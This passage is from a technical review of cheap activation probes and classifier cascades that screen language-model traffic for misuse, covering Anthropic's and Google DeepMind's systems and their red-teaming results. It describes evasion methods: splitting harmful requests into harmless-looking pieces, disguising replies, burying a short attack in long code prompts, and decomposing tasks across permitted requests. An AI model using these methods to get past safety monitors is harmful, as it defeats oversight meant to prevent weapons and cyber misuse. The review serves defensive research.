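Nearly all of the gain came from predicting delegation value. Using the second probe to fill a fixed quota in each batch, as the median rule does, still improved AUROC by 3.8 points and accuracy by the same 2.8 points. One method replaces scores and the other averages them, but the advantage persisted at low and moderate budgets when both combined scores the same way.

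The results for each dataset suggest where the gain comes from. The next table uses a budget of 20%.

| Dataset | Mean delegation value | Escalated by median rule | Escalated by delegation-value probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH (harmful requests) | +0.238 | 11.4% | 31.8% |
| MTS-Dialog (doctors and patients) | +0.140 | 11.3% | 31.5% |
| MTSamples (clinical notes) | +0.102 | 14.5% | 8.0% |
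| ToolACE (tool use) | +0.093 | 35.3% | 7.5% |

The median rule used the expert most on tool-use conversations, where the expert helped least. The second probe moved those calls to the datasets where the expert helped most. Recognizing the type of conversation could explain part of this improvement, but not all of it, because the conversations the probe selected had a higher mean value than their dataset as a whole in all four cases.

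The method matters more when the expert is weak. Pona and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.2 1B as the expert, which did worse than the probe on average. At a 35% budget, the new method beat the median rule by 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy. The median rule has to use its whole budget, so at 80% it calls the weak expert on 80% of conversations. The new method discards thresholds that use more of the budget without improving results on held-out data, and it stopped at about 35% even when the budget was larger.

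One reason for caution about these gains is that the second probe's predictions correlated only loosely with the true delegation values. The rank correlation was 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one, so the probe must miss many conversations where the expert would help.

The new method also had more information in this comparison. Its second probe was trained on 1,380 labelled conversations from the same four datasets, while the first probe was trained only on the synthetic examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved their probe considerably, and that with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama 70B. An operator with 1,380 labels could instead use them to improve the first probe, which might remove some of the confident mistakes that the second probe is meant to find.

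Pona and colleagues choose λ with a statistical test that guarantees, at 90% confidence, either that the share of escalated conversations stays within the budget or that the average error stays below a limit. Neither version guarantees recall on hard conversations. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, a system that clears every conversation has an average error of 0.1% and would meet almost any limit. An auditor who needs a guarantee about missed cases would have to define the error over high-stakes conversations alone and collect enough of them for the test.

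### Probes with more than one price

All these cascades go straight from a nearly free probe to a language model that costs about a million times as much. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, fill in part of the gap with a probe that does more work on doubtful prompts. They average the activations over all tokens to get one vector *z*, and start with an ordinary linear probe. They then add terms of higher degree:

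P(z) = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, with k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64

The higher terms let the probe respond to combinations of numbers. For example, suppose *a* and *b* are each 1 when their property is present and 0 otherwise. The second-degree expression *a* + *b* − 2*ab* is then 1 when exactly one of the two properties is present and 0 otherwise. A linear score can't single out those cases.

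The researchers train the probe one degree at a time and freeze the earlier terms, so that it works as a classifier wherever the calculation stops. After each degree, the system converts the running total to a probability and stops if the probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Suppose it stops below 0.2 or above 0.8. A linear score of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.60, so the system computes the second-degree term. If that adds 2.3, the probability rises to 0.94 and the system stops.

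On Gemma 3 27B, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and the full polynomial has about 1.4 million. Oldfield and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are bad. On WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many deliberate attacks, the linear probe scored 86.9 and the full polynomial scored 88.5. Stopping early often performed about as well as the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than the linear probe.

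The gain was smaller in some other models. On Qwen3 30B, the polynomial probe scored 85.6 at the best layer, compared with 85.5 for the linear probe. Some categories of harm benefited much more than the average, with accuracy rising by up to 10 points. Adding higher-order terms sometimes lowered performance.

In a cascade that ends with a language model, stopping the polynomial early saves very little money, because even the full polynomial is thousands of times smaller than the language model. The polynomial's lower false positive rate matters more. Oldfield and colleagues tested their probes on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic. The polynomial wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe, and had a recall of 82%, compared with 79%. If every flagged prompt went to the language model, using the polynomial instead of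 the linear probe would cut the cost of checking harmless prompts by about a third.

Early stopping has the same main weakness as uncertainty routing. If the linear part gives a harmful prompt a near-zero probability of being harmful, the system stops without computing the terms that might have corrected the error.

*D²-Monitor* (2026) uses a less direct sign of difficulty than the usual single uncertainty score. It monitors diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a whole draft over many steps. A small probe scores every step, and the system counts the steps that score close to the decision boundary. If the count exceeds a limit, a larger probe examines the stretch that contains those steps.

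Computation can also grow with the number of things an operator wants to detect, since each needs its own probe. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) make each probe a short logical rule over a few sparse autoencoder features. The rule combines yes-or-no facts about whether each feature is active on the last token, on any token, or on at least two tokens. A rule for spam might flag a message if a feature for special offers is active on any token and a feature for personal address is not active on the last token. The researchers fix the rule's size when they build it, so, unlike the polynomial, it takes the same amount of computation for every message.

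Across 24 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, these rules used an average of 3.8 features and were right 80.5% of the time. A conventional probe on all 16,384 features of one layer reached 81.7%, and the best probes on raw activations reached 83.8%. The small rules had the advantage of access to every layer and token. When Spanioli and David restricted them to the same layer and token as the conventional probe, the rules' accuracy fell to 74.0%.

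On 13 tasks where the label depends on what a text mentions, including spam and sentiment, the rules beat the conventional feature probe by an average of 2.6 points. On 11 tasks that depend on how statements relate to each other, such as whether one sentence follows from another, they were 5.6 points worse. Recognizing many dangerous requests is a task of the second kind, because the same words can appear in a request for help with an attack and in a question about preventing one.

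The rules add very little overhead. Each takes about 26 kilobytes of memory, and a server running 1,000 of them kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed. Many of the 1,000 were synthetic, so this test measured overhead and not accuracy.

In a cascade, however, the calls to the language model would soon cost more than running the rules. If 48 rules each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, and their mistakes were independent, together they would escalate 38% of harmless conversations. Each rule returns only yes or no, so the operator couldn't reduce this share by escalating only the highest scores. The operator would need stricter rules, which miss more harmful conversations, or another probe to rank the flagged conversations before the language model reads any.

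## Anthropic's classifiers, where only flagged exchanges are checked again

Anthropic runs a probe on live traffic to its Claude models, and a second classifier, a language model, checks only the exchanges (a user's prompt and the model's reply) that the probe flags. This one-sided filter is simpler than routing by uncertainty or by predicted benefit. It is meant to stop jailbreaks, which get harmful answers out of a model despite its safeguards, especially answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

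### Candidate filters in 2025

The design grew out of the 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues, who looked for a first filter that reuses what the main model has already computed. They trained every candidate on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts by people who had attacked an earlier system.

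Some candidates were linear probes. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because the dangerous part of a long prompt can be a tiny share of it. A better version scores each token and keeps an exponential moving average *m* of the scores *s*:

mₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 mₜ₋₁

The output is the highest value that *m* reaches in the prompt. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt has four consecutive tokens that score 0.9, and the rest score 0.1. The moving average climbs from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, while the plain average over the prompt is 0.103.

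The researchers also built candidates by retraining a copy of the main model's last layer or last few layers to classify prompts. These candidates shared the main model's earlier layers. Retraining one layer gave slightly better results than a separate classifier that uses a quarter as much compute as the main model. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear further gain. The moving-average probe performed somewhere between separate classifiers that use 2% and 9% of the main model's compute.

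Using either the probe or the one-layer model as a first stage before a full-size classifier reduced the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. The better choice depends on the budget. Anthropic keeps the real costs confidential, but the study uses illustrative figures of 0.1% of the full-size model's cost for the probe and 4.25% for the one-layer model. With a budget of 10% of the full-size model's cost, the one-layer model could escalate 5.75% of harmless prompts and the probe 9.9%. With a budget of 5%, the one-layer model could escalate only 0.75% and the probe 4.9%. Below 5%, the probe was the best first stage.

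### How a weak filter can improve a strong judge

Some of these cascades did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone, even though the filter could only reduce the number of prompts that classifier received. This is because a loose filter removes many more of the full-size classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections, so the operator can make that classifier more sensitive without increasing false alarms overall.

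Suppose the strong classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 95% at a rate of 4%. Suppose also that a filter in front of it passes on 99% of harmful prompts and 25% of harmless ones, and that the two make independent errors. The operator can then use the more sensitive setting without raising the overall false positive rate, which is 25% of 4%, or 1%. Recall rises from 90% to about 94%, which is 99% of 95%.

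This gain depends on the filter flagging 99% of attacks. If attackers learned to write prompts that the filter clears 30% of the time, recall would fall to 70% of 95%, or about 67%. The strong classifier alone would still catch 90%, provided the new prompts were no harder for it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a slightly weaker first stage could give attackers a significant advantage. The attackers in their data had worked against other models, without access to the new detectors. A probe might perform worse under direct attack, partly because it is built into the model that the attacker is manipulating.

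When the first filter's threshold is high, the cascade can do worse than the filter alone, because it treats every exchange below the threshold as equally harmless and discards the filter's ranking. The researchers suggested including the filter's score in the final decision, and Anthropic later did so.

### Four systems under attack

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by comparing four systems that Anthropic had exposed to paid attackers. The "constitution" in the name is a written list of rules about what the model may and may not help with, which a language model uses to generate training examples.

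The oldest system has one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Attackers got past it by spreading out the harmful content so that neither classifier received enough to flag. They broke a request into harmless-looking pieces, or had the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only next to the prompt. Such attacks make the model less capable. The researchers tested two that split up the request and disguised the reply, though in ways that didn't depend on the prompt. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other. This gap suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability less.

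The second system replaces the pair with one exchange classifier, a retrained Claude Haiku 3.5. It reads the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it, always together with the prompt. This takes 50% more compute than the old pair, which used a smaller model for replies.

The third system is a cascade of two exchange classifiers. In the fourth, a linear probe takes the place of the first classifier.

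| System | Relative compute | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Weaknesses per thousand attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

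A serious weakness is a single attack strategy that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

The last system is by far the cheapest, but it refuses somewhat more traffic than the two before it. The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic advertises is relative to the 0.38% refusal rate of the classifiers it first described in 2025. Those classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while the new system adds about 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4.

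### Where the compute goes

In the two-classifier cascade, the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and reads everything. It escalates about 10% of traffic. With the second classifier's price as the unit, the cost per exchange is

⅓ + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage therefore accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the total. Halving the price of the first classifier would save 38%, while halving the number of escalations would save 12%. In the earlier example of a million items, by contrast, the cheap judge cost a thousandth as much as the expensive one, and nearly all the money went on needless escalations.

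Much of the drop from 150 to 27.8 had nothing to do with the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues had also moved to a newer second-stage model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made the software more efficient, which reduced the cost threefold by itself. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. (The rounded prices above would predict 2.3.)

A probe removes this large fixed cost, because it is nearly free to run even when it reads every layer. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the cost per exchange becomes

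≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is 7.9 times less than 0.433, the same ratio as between 27.8 and 3.5 in the table. The second stage now uses almost all the compute, so halving the number of escalations would nearly halve the total.

The 5.5% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting what users saw. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate 55,000 to the second classifier, and the other 945,000 would get no second check. The system would refuse 500, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges would still go through.

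### Training a probe on unfinished replies

The probe has to estimate the probability of harm at every token so that the system can stop a harmful reply while the model is still writing it. But the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on the shared opening, even though that opening is harmless.

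Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. The first smooths the scores. If *aₜ* is the activations at token *t*, joined together from all layers, the raw score is zₜ = w·aₜ + b, and training uses the average over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

These scores are log-odds, so 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Suppose one token scores 14 and the 15 before it score −2. The last token's score alone would put the probability of harm near 1, but the average is −1, a probability of 0.27. Only a run of suspicious tokens raises the average much. In use, the system replaces the window with a moving average like the one in the 2025 study, because that requires storing only one number between tokens.

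The second change weights the tokens during training:

loss = Σ vₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), where vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here *y* is the label of the exchange, and ℓ is the negative log of the probability the probe gives that label. The setting τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. The researchers used τ = 1.

Suppose an exchange has three scored positions, with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3. The last one gets 99.8% of the weight.

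| True label | Plain average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe should give the opening a low score and raise its score at the end. The weighted loss barely penalizes this pattern, whereas the plain average would push the probe to raise its score on the opening too. If the exchange is harmless, the last score is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is three times the plain average. The larger penalty suits the task because a single flag is enough to cut off a reply.

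The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had not used in training. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. Reading all layers worked better than reading a few, and about 1.4% of attacks got past the all-layer probe. That probe beat the small classifier previously used as the first stage and nearly matched the retrained Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

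### Combining the two scores

When the probe escalates an exchange, the second classifier doesn't decide alone. The system combines both log-odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.2 and the system refuses, even though the classifier scored the exchange as harmless. To prevent the refusal, the classifier's score would have to be below −2.44. The classifier can still prevent refusals for most of the harmless exchanges that the probe escalates, since many will have only moderate probe scores.

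Keeping the probe's score improves the result because it adds more information to a classifier's score than a second classifier's score would. On the attack data, the probe's and classifier's scores had a lower rank correlation than the scores of the two external classifiers. Averaging the probe with Haiku 4.5 stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than averaging the two external classifiers, which costs more to run. The researchers picked the best weights on the test data itself, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well.

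On the same data, a cascade of this kind stopped more attacks than running Haiku 4.5 on every exchange, with a hundredth of the compute. The savings are smaller in production, where escalating 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier takes about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run it on all traffic.

The combined score also gives an attacker more reason to target the probe. Lowering the probe's score by 1 makes escalation less likely, and if the exchange is escalated anyway, the final score still falls by 0.55.

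### The same design for cyberattacks

Anthropic has since extended the cascade to other kinds of misuse. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, a probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A language model then judges the flagged exchange, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the exchange is blocked. On most interfaces, an older and less capable model answers the blocked request instead.

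Detecting a conversation's topic is easier than detecting harmful intent. To evade a topic probe, an attacker has to hide that the conversation is about cybersecurity. But the probe also flags a lot of legitimate security work, which the second stage must then check.

Anthropic also makes its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, the previous version. The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

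Better training can reduce false alarms without simply loosening a threshold. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote its biology rules to describe permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The company checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no figures for misses before and after the retraining.

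On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

### Red-teaming and the exchanges the probe clears

Red-teaming means paying or asking people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants in Anthropic's programme could earn up to $35,000, and they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-based system. None found a universal jailbreak, defined here as a strategy that gets the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model.

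This is much better evidence than the 2025 study had, because the attackers here targeted the system that contained the probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are harder to manipulate than its output. The result fits that claim, and at least doesn't support the earlier worry that a probe would collapse under direct attack.

These results are too little evidence to rank the systems. If the probe-based system were as weak as the two-classifier cascade, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 serious weaknesses on average. Assuming the finds are independent random events, the chance of seeing one or none would be 48%. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance of seeing so few would be about 12%. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the two cascades, replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with grading guides, and paying more for universal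 attacks.

The figure of 0.00505 per thousand attempts counts serious weaknesses, so it doesn't measure the share of harmful exchanges that the probe misses. A strategy that gets dangerous answers to five questions doesn't count as a serious weakness, however easily it gets past the probe. Many attempts would have failed for other reasons, such as the model refusing. The published count also combines failures at both stages, so it is unclear whether the probe cleared the one successful attack or escalated it.

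More skilled attackers find more weaknesses. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but outside experts did, using automated tools and substantial effort. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, over 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak, while the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the blogger thezvi notes that the institute appears to be much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new jailbreaks.

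Some misuse would escape even a cascade that judged every exchange correctly. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks of its cyber safeguards. In ten of them, the testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and never showed the model the overall goal. Four of those sessions led to a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. The probe's recall would look perfect in such a case if it were measured one exchange at a time, because no single exchange was bad.

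Someone has to examine traffic that the probe cleared to learn what it misses in ordinary use. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and false alarms. It also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, according to a document it published in May 2025.

A configuration error led to a much larger check of unscreened traffic. For eleven months until April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges from its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An internal setting had switched off blocking and logging. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period.

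Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The exercise shows that an operator can afford to run a capable model over a very large body of past traffic, at least once. It doesn't give the probe's miss rate, because these exchanges had bypassed the classifiers and the count excludes any misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to recognize.

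## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini and long inputs

Google also screens live traffic with probes. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their results guided the misuse probes that now run in Gemini. Unlike Anthropic's one-sided filter, the Gemini cascade has two thresholds, and a language model reads only the prompts that score between them.

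Long prompts caused the worst failures. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and some probes that worked well on short prompts missed nearly every attack in long ones.

### Short training prompts, long test prompts

The training set had 3,175 examples, none of them long. The researchers tested the probes on ordinary prompts, harmless questions about cybersecurity, and five kinds of attack. They made long ordinary prompts by adding code from public repositories to real coding requests until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made long attacks by putting a short harmful request at the start of similar code, at the end, or just before the last repository. An attacker could do the same by pasting in a few projects.

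The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores over the prompt. Suppose the probe flags a prompt when its average score is above 0, and a prompt contains a 300-token harmful request. Each token in the request scores 5, and every other token scores −1.

| How the probe combines the scores | 600-token prompt | 900,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.00 | −0.998 |
| Attention-weighted average | 4.96 | −0.72 |
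| Highest single token | 5 | 5 |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 5 | 5 |

With a plain average, the long attack scores −0.998 and a harmless prompt of the same length scores −1. Each harmful token would have to score about 3,000 to lift the attack's average above 0.

An attention probe learns which tokens should count most, but a long enough input can still outweigh them. In the example, each harmful token has about 148 (e⁵) times the weight of an ordinary one. The harmful request has 99% of the total weight in the short prompt, but less than 5% in the long one, which has nearly 900,000 ordinary tokens.

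The averaging probe missed 99.13% of long attacks and 13.69% of short ones. The standard attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks and 9.98% of short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text, missed 6.06% of long attacks and 8.58% of short ones.

A second judge can't fix this, because a long attack that scores almost the same as harmless code falls below the lower threshold and isn't escalated to it. Lowering that threshold enough to escalate the attack would also escalate most long prompts.

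### Maxima and rolling windows

Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe passes each activation through a small network to get a vector *y*, and several heads, each with its own learned direction *v*, look for their highest-scoring token:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Adding harmless text to a prompt can raise the maximum token score but can't lower it. If one harmless token in a million scores high enough to trigger the probe, and such tokens occur independently, a harmless 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

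The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and outputs the highest of these averages:

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, with j from t − 9 to t; output = maxₜ v̄ₜ

Here *vⱼ* is a token's score and *αⱼ* is its weight. With equal weights, one token scoring 5 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.4, which is too low to trigger the probe. Ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 5 give an average of 5, however long the prompt is.

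| Judge | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | False alarms, short ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 1.01% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 0.3% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 1.12% |
| Rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
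| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The 20-head version of MultiMax caught every long attack but also flagged four in five long ordinary prompts, which made it useless. The moving-average probe, a design from Anthropic's 2025 study, also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Rolling-window probes had slightly lower recall but far fewer false alarms. Their apparent lead over Flash on long attacks is small. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks, of which the rolling-window probes would have missed 7 and Flash 14.

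Rolling windows fixed the problem with long inputs, but the probe still missed many disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the rolling-window probe missed 42.46% of them and Flash missed 20.65%. On conversations that become malicious over several turns, the probe missed 26.25% and Flash missed 13.51%. The probe did better than Flash on a collection of known jailbreaks, missing 2.41% while Flash missed 8.74%.

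The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at maximum-like designs, although the researchers had not suggested them. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long ordinary prompts. The comparison slightly favours this design because the feedback that guided the search included some long prompts.

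A probe that uses the maximum score can also trigger on technical vocabulary. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, and penalized uneven scores in harmless exchanges. At a 1% false positive rate, this improved detection by 35.55% over strong earlier probes. The windows can overlap, so a single stretch of 23 tokens can supply all eight. The method therefore requires a longer suspicious passage, but not necessarily evidence from separate parts of the text. Their test exchanges about weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens, so it is unclear how well the method would detect a one-line request in a million tokens of code.

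### Training on long prompts

An ordinary attention probe can handle long prompts if its training includes them. In the worked example, widening the harmful tokens' lead in the attention calculation from 5 to 8 would give them half the total weight even in the long prompt. Training only on short prompts does little to encourage such a large lead.

Cost makes it hard to train probes on long inputs. Activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory, so Kramár and colleagues had to keep swapping data in and out, which made training cost 22 times as much. A developer might accept that for one probe, but a search over thousands of designs would become very expensive.

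Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, did train their probe for Reflection AI's Beam model on long conversations. The 52,387 conversations had a median length of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of 221,200. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk separately. The probe updates a small running memory at every token, so it doesn't need to average over the whole conversation.

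With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, this probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model given a prompt, whereas the probe was trained on over a million labelled chunks. A version of the probe trained with one label per conversation was worse at locating harm but better at telling whether a conversation contained any. Conversation labels might therefore work better for a cascade that escalates whole conversations.

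Adapting to long inputs doesn't always require training. The kNNGuard method compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, and *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) recommends using a separate set of long examples for long prompts and, for content moderation, also sampling activations every 256 tokens. Comparing long prompts with other long prompts is a sensible precaution for trained probes too, because a threshold set on short text may be wrong for long text.

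### Error weights and the choice of threshold

To compare judges on a single scale, Kramár and colleagues combine their error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions and 5 for missed attacks. Their published totals fit this formula:

E = (50A + 2H + 5M) / 57

*A* is the average false positive rate on ordinary prompts, *H* is the average false positive rate on security questions, and *M* is the average miss rate over the five attack sets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, *A* is 0.5%, *H* is 16.88% and *M* is 11.51%, so *E* is (25.0 + 33.8 + 57.5)/57, or 2.04%.

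The heavy weight on ordinary traffic reflects how rare attacks are. It makes one extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate count as much as ten extra points in the missed-attack rate. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, each missed attack counts about 100 times as much as a false alarm. If one in 100,000 is an attack, the ratio is about 10,000.

The weights also determine the threshold, because the researchers pick the threshold that minimizes the weighted error on validation data. In an earlier round, they gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The next table compares the results for the rolling-window probe.

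| Weight on missed attacks | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 16.71% | 9.96% | 69.61% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |

On short prompts with the old weights, the strict threshold in the first row scores 50 × 0.21 + 16.71 = 27.2 and the looser threshold in the second row scores 43.6. Lower is better, so the strict threshold is preferred. With a weight of 5 on misses, the scores are 94.1 and 77.9, so the looser threshold is preferred. The researchers changed the weight because the old one produced extremely high miss rates.

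A single weighted error score can hide a complete failure on one kind of attack. Under the old weights, a standard attention probe that missed 92.21% of long attacks tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.94%. Even under the new weights, missing every long attack adds only 1.75 points to the total, as much as false alarms on 4% of long ordinary prompts. An auditor who cares about long inputs should check the miss rate on long attacks separately.

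The weights may also explain a contradiction in the study. Kramár and colleagues write that their best rolling-window probe outperforms all the language models, but their results table gives that probe an error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. Two rolling-window probes did beat both models under the old weights, so the claim may have been written before the weights changed.

A probe's performance also depends on the validation data used to select it. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error, but the validation prompts were all short. For the standard attention probe, the chosen run had a test error of 3.5%, while the best of the 100 had 1.8%, which was lower than Flash's. That best run almost certainly caught most of the long attacks, because missing 88% of them would alone add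 1.5 points to its error. The 1.8% figure is optimistic because the run was picked by its test result. Still, the researchers might have found a good attention probe without training on long prompts if they had added some to the validation set.

### Tracing the frontier with two thresholds

For the cascade, Kramár and colleagues used the rolling-window probe with the lower and upper thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. Each pair of thresholds gives one combination of cost and error. Trying every pair is slow, so they started with the language model reading every prompt, then handed prompts to the probe from both ends of the probe's ranking.

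Let *L(k)* be the change in weighted error when the probe clears the *k* lowest-scoring prompts, and *R(k)* the change when it flags the *k* highest-scoring ones. As long as the two groups don't overlap, the total change is the sum of the two. At each step, the method takes whichever move adds the least error per call saved. In this example with 1,000 prompts, the first and last errors are the measured ones for Flash and the probe, and the rest are invented:

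| Who decides | Prompts Flash reads | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Flash decides everything | 1,000 | 2.04% |
| The probe flags the top 20 | 980 | 1.94% |
| The probe also clears the bottom 700 | 280 | 1.74% |
| The probe also clears the next 200 | 80 | 1.70% |
| The probe decides everything | 0 | 2.64% |

The table, read from the bottom up, shows why more escalation can raise the error. The first 80 calls go to prompts that the probe often gets wrong, and they lower the error a lot. After that, Flash mostly receives prompts that the probe had already judged correctly, and it gets some of them wrong. False alarms on ordinary prompts raise the error most because they have a weight of 50.

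An operator whose budget falls between two points can apply one point's pair of thresholds to some prompts and the other's to the rest. But if the operator assigns the pairs at random, an attacker can resubmit a prompt until it gets the more lenient pair. An operator at the lowest-error point never needs to mix pairs.

In the real results, consulting Flash on about 8% of prompts gave the lowest error, below that of either judge alone. An appendix gives 3% for what appears to be the same setting. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts were equally long, running Flash on 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them, so the fiftieth probably refers to a cascade that consults Flash less often. Flash was a better second judge than the more expensive Pro at every level of spending.

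The error bars are wide, and most of the 95% intervals overlap. Much of the uncertainty comes from the probe, since the best probe from another 100 training runs could be noticeably better or worse. The researchers also chose the best operating points using the test data, which makes those results look slightly better than they should. The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak, though the large saving is well supported.

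### Long inputs and the second judge

Escalating a long prompt to a language model helps only if the model can find the harmful part. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three Gemini models tested, missed 55.41% of long attacks, so as the second judge in a cascade it could miss many of the attacks that a good probe had escalated.

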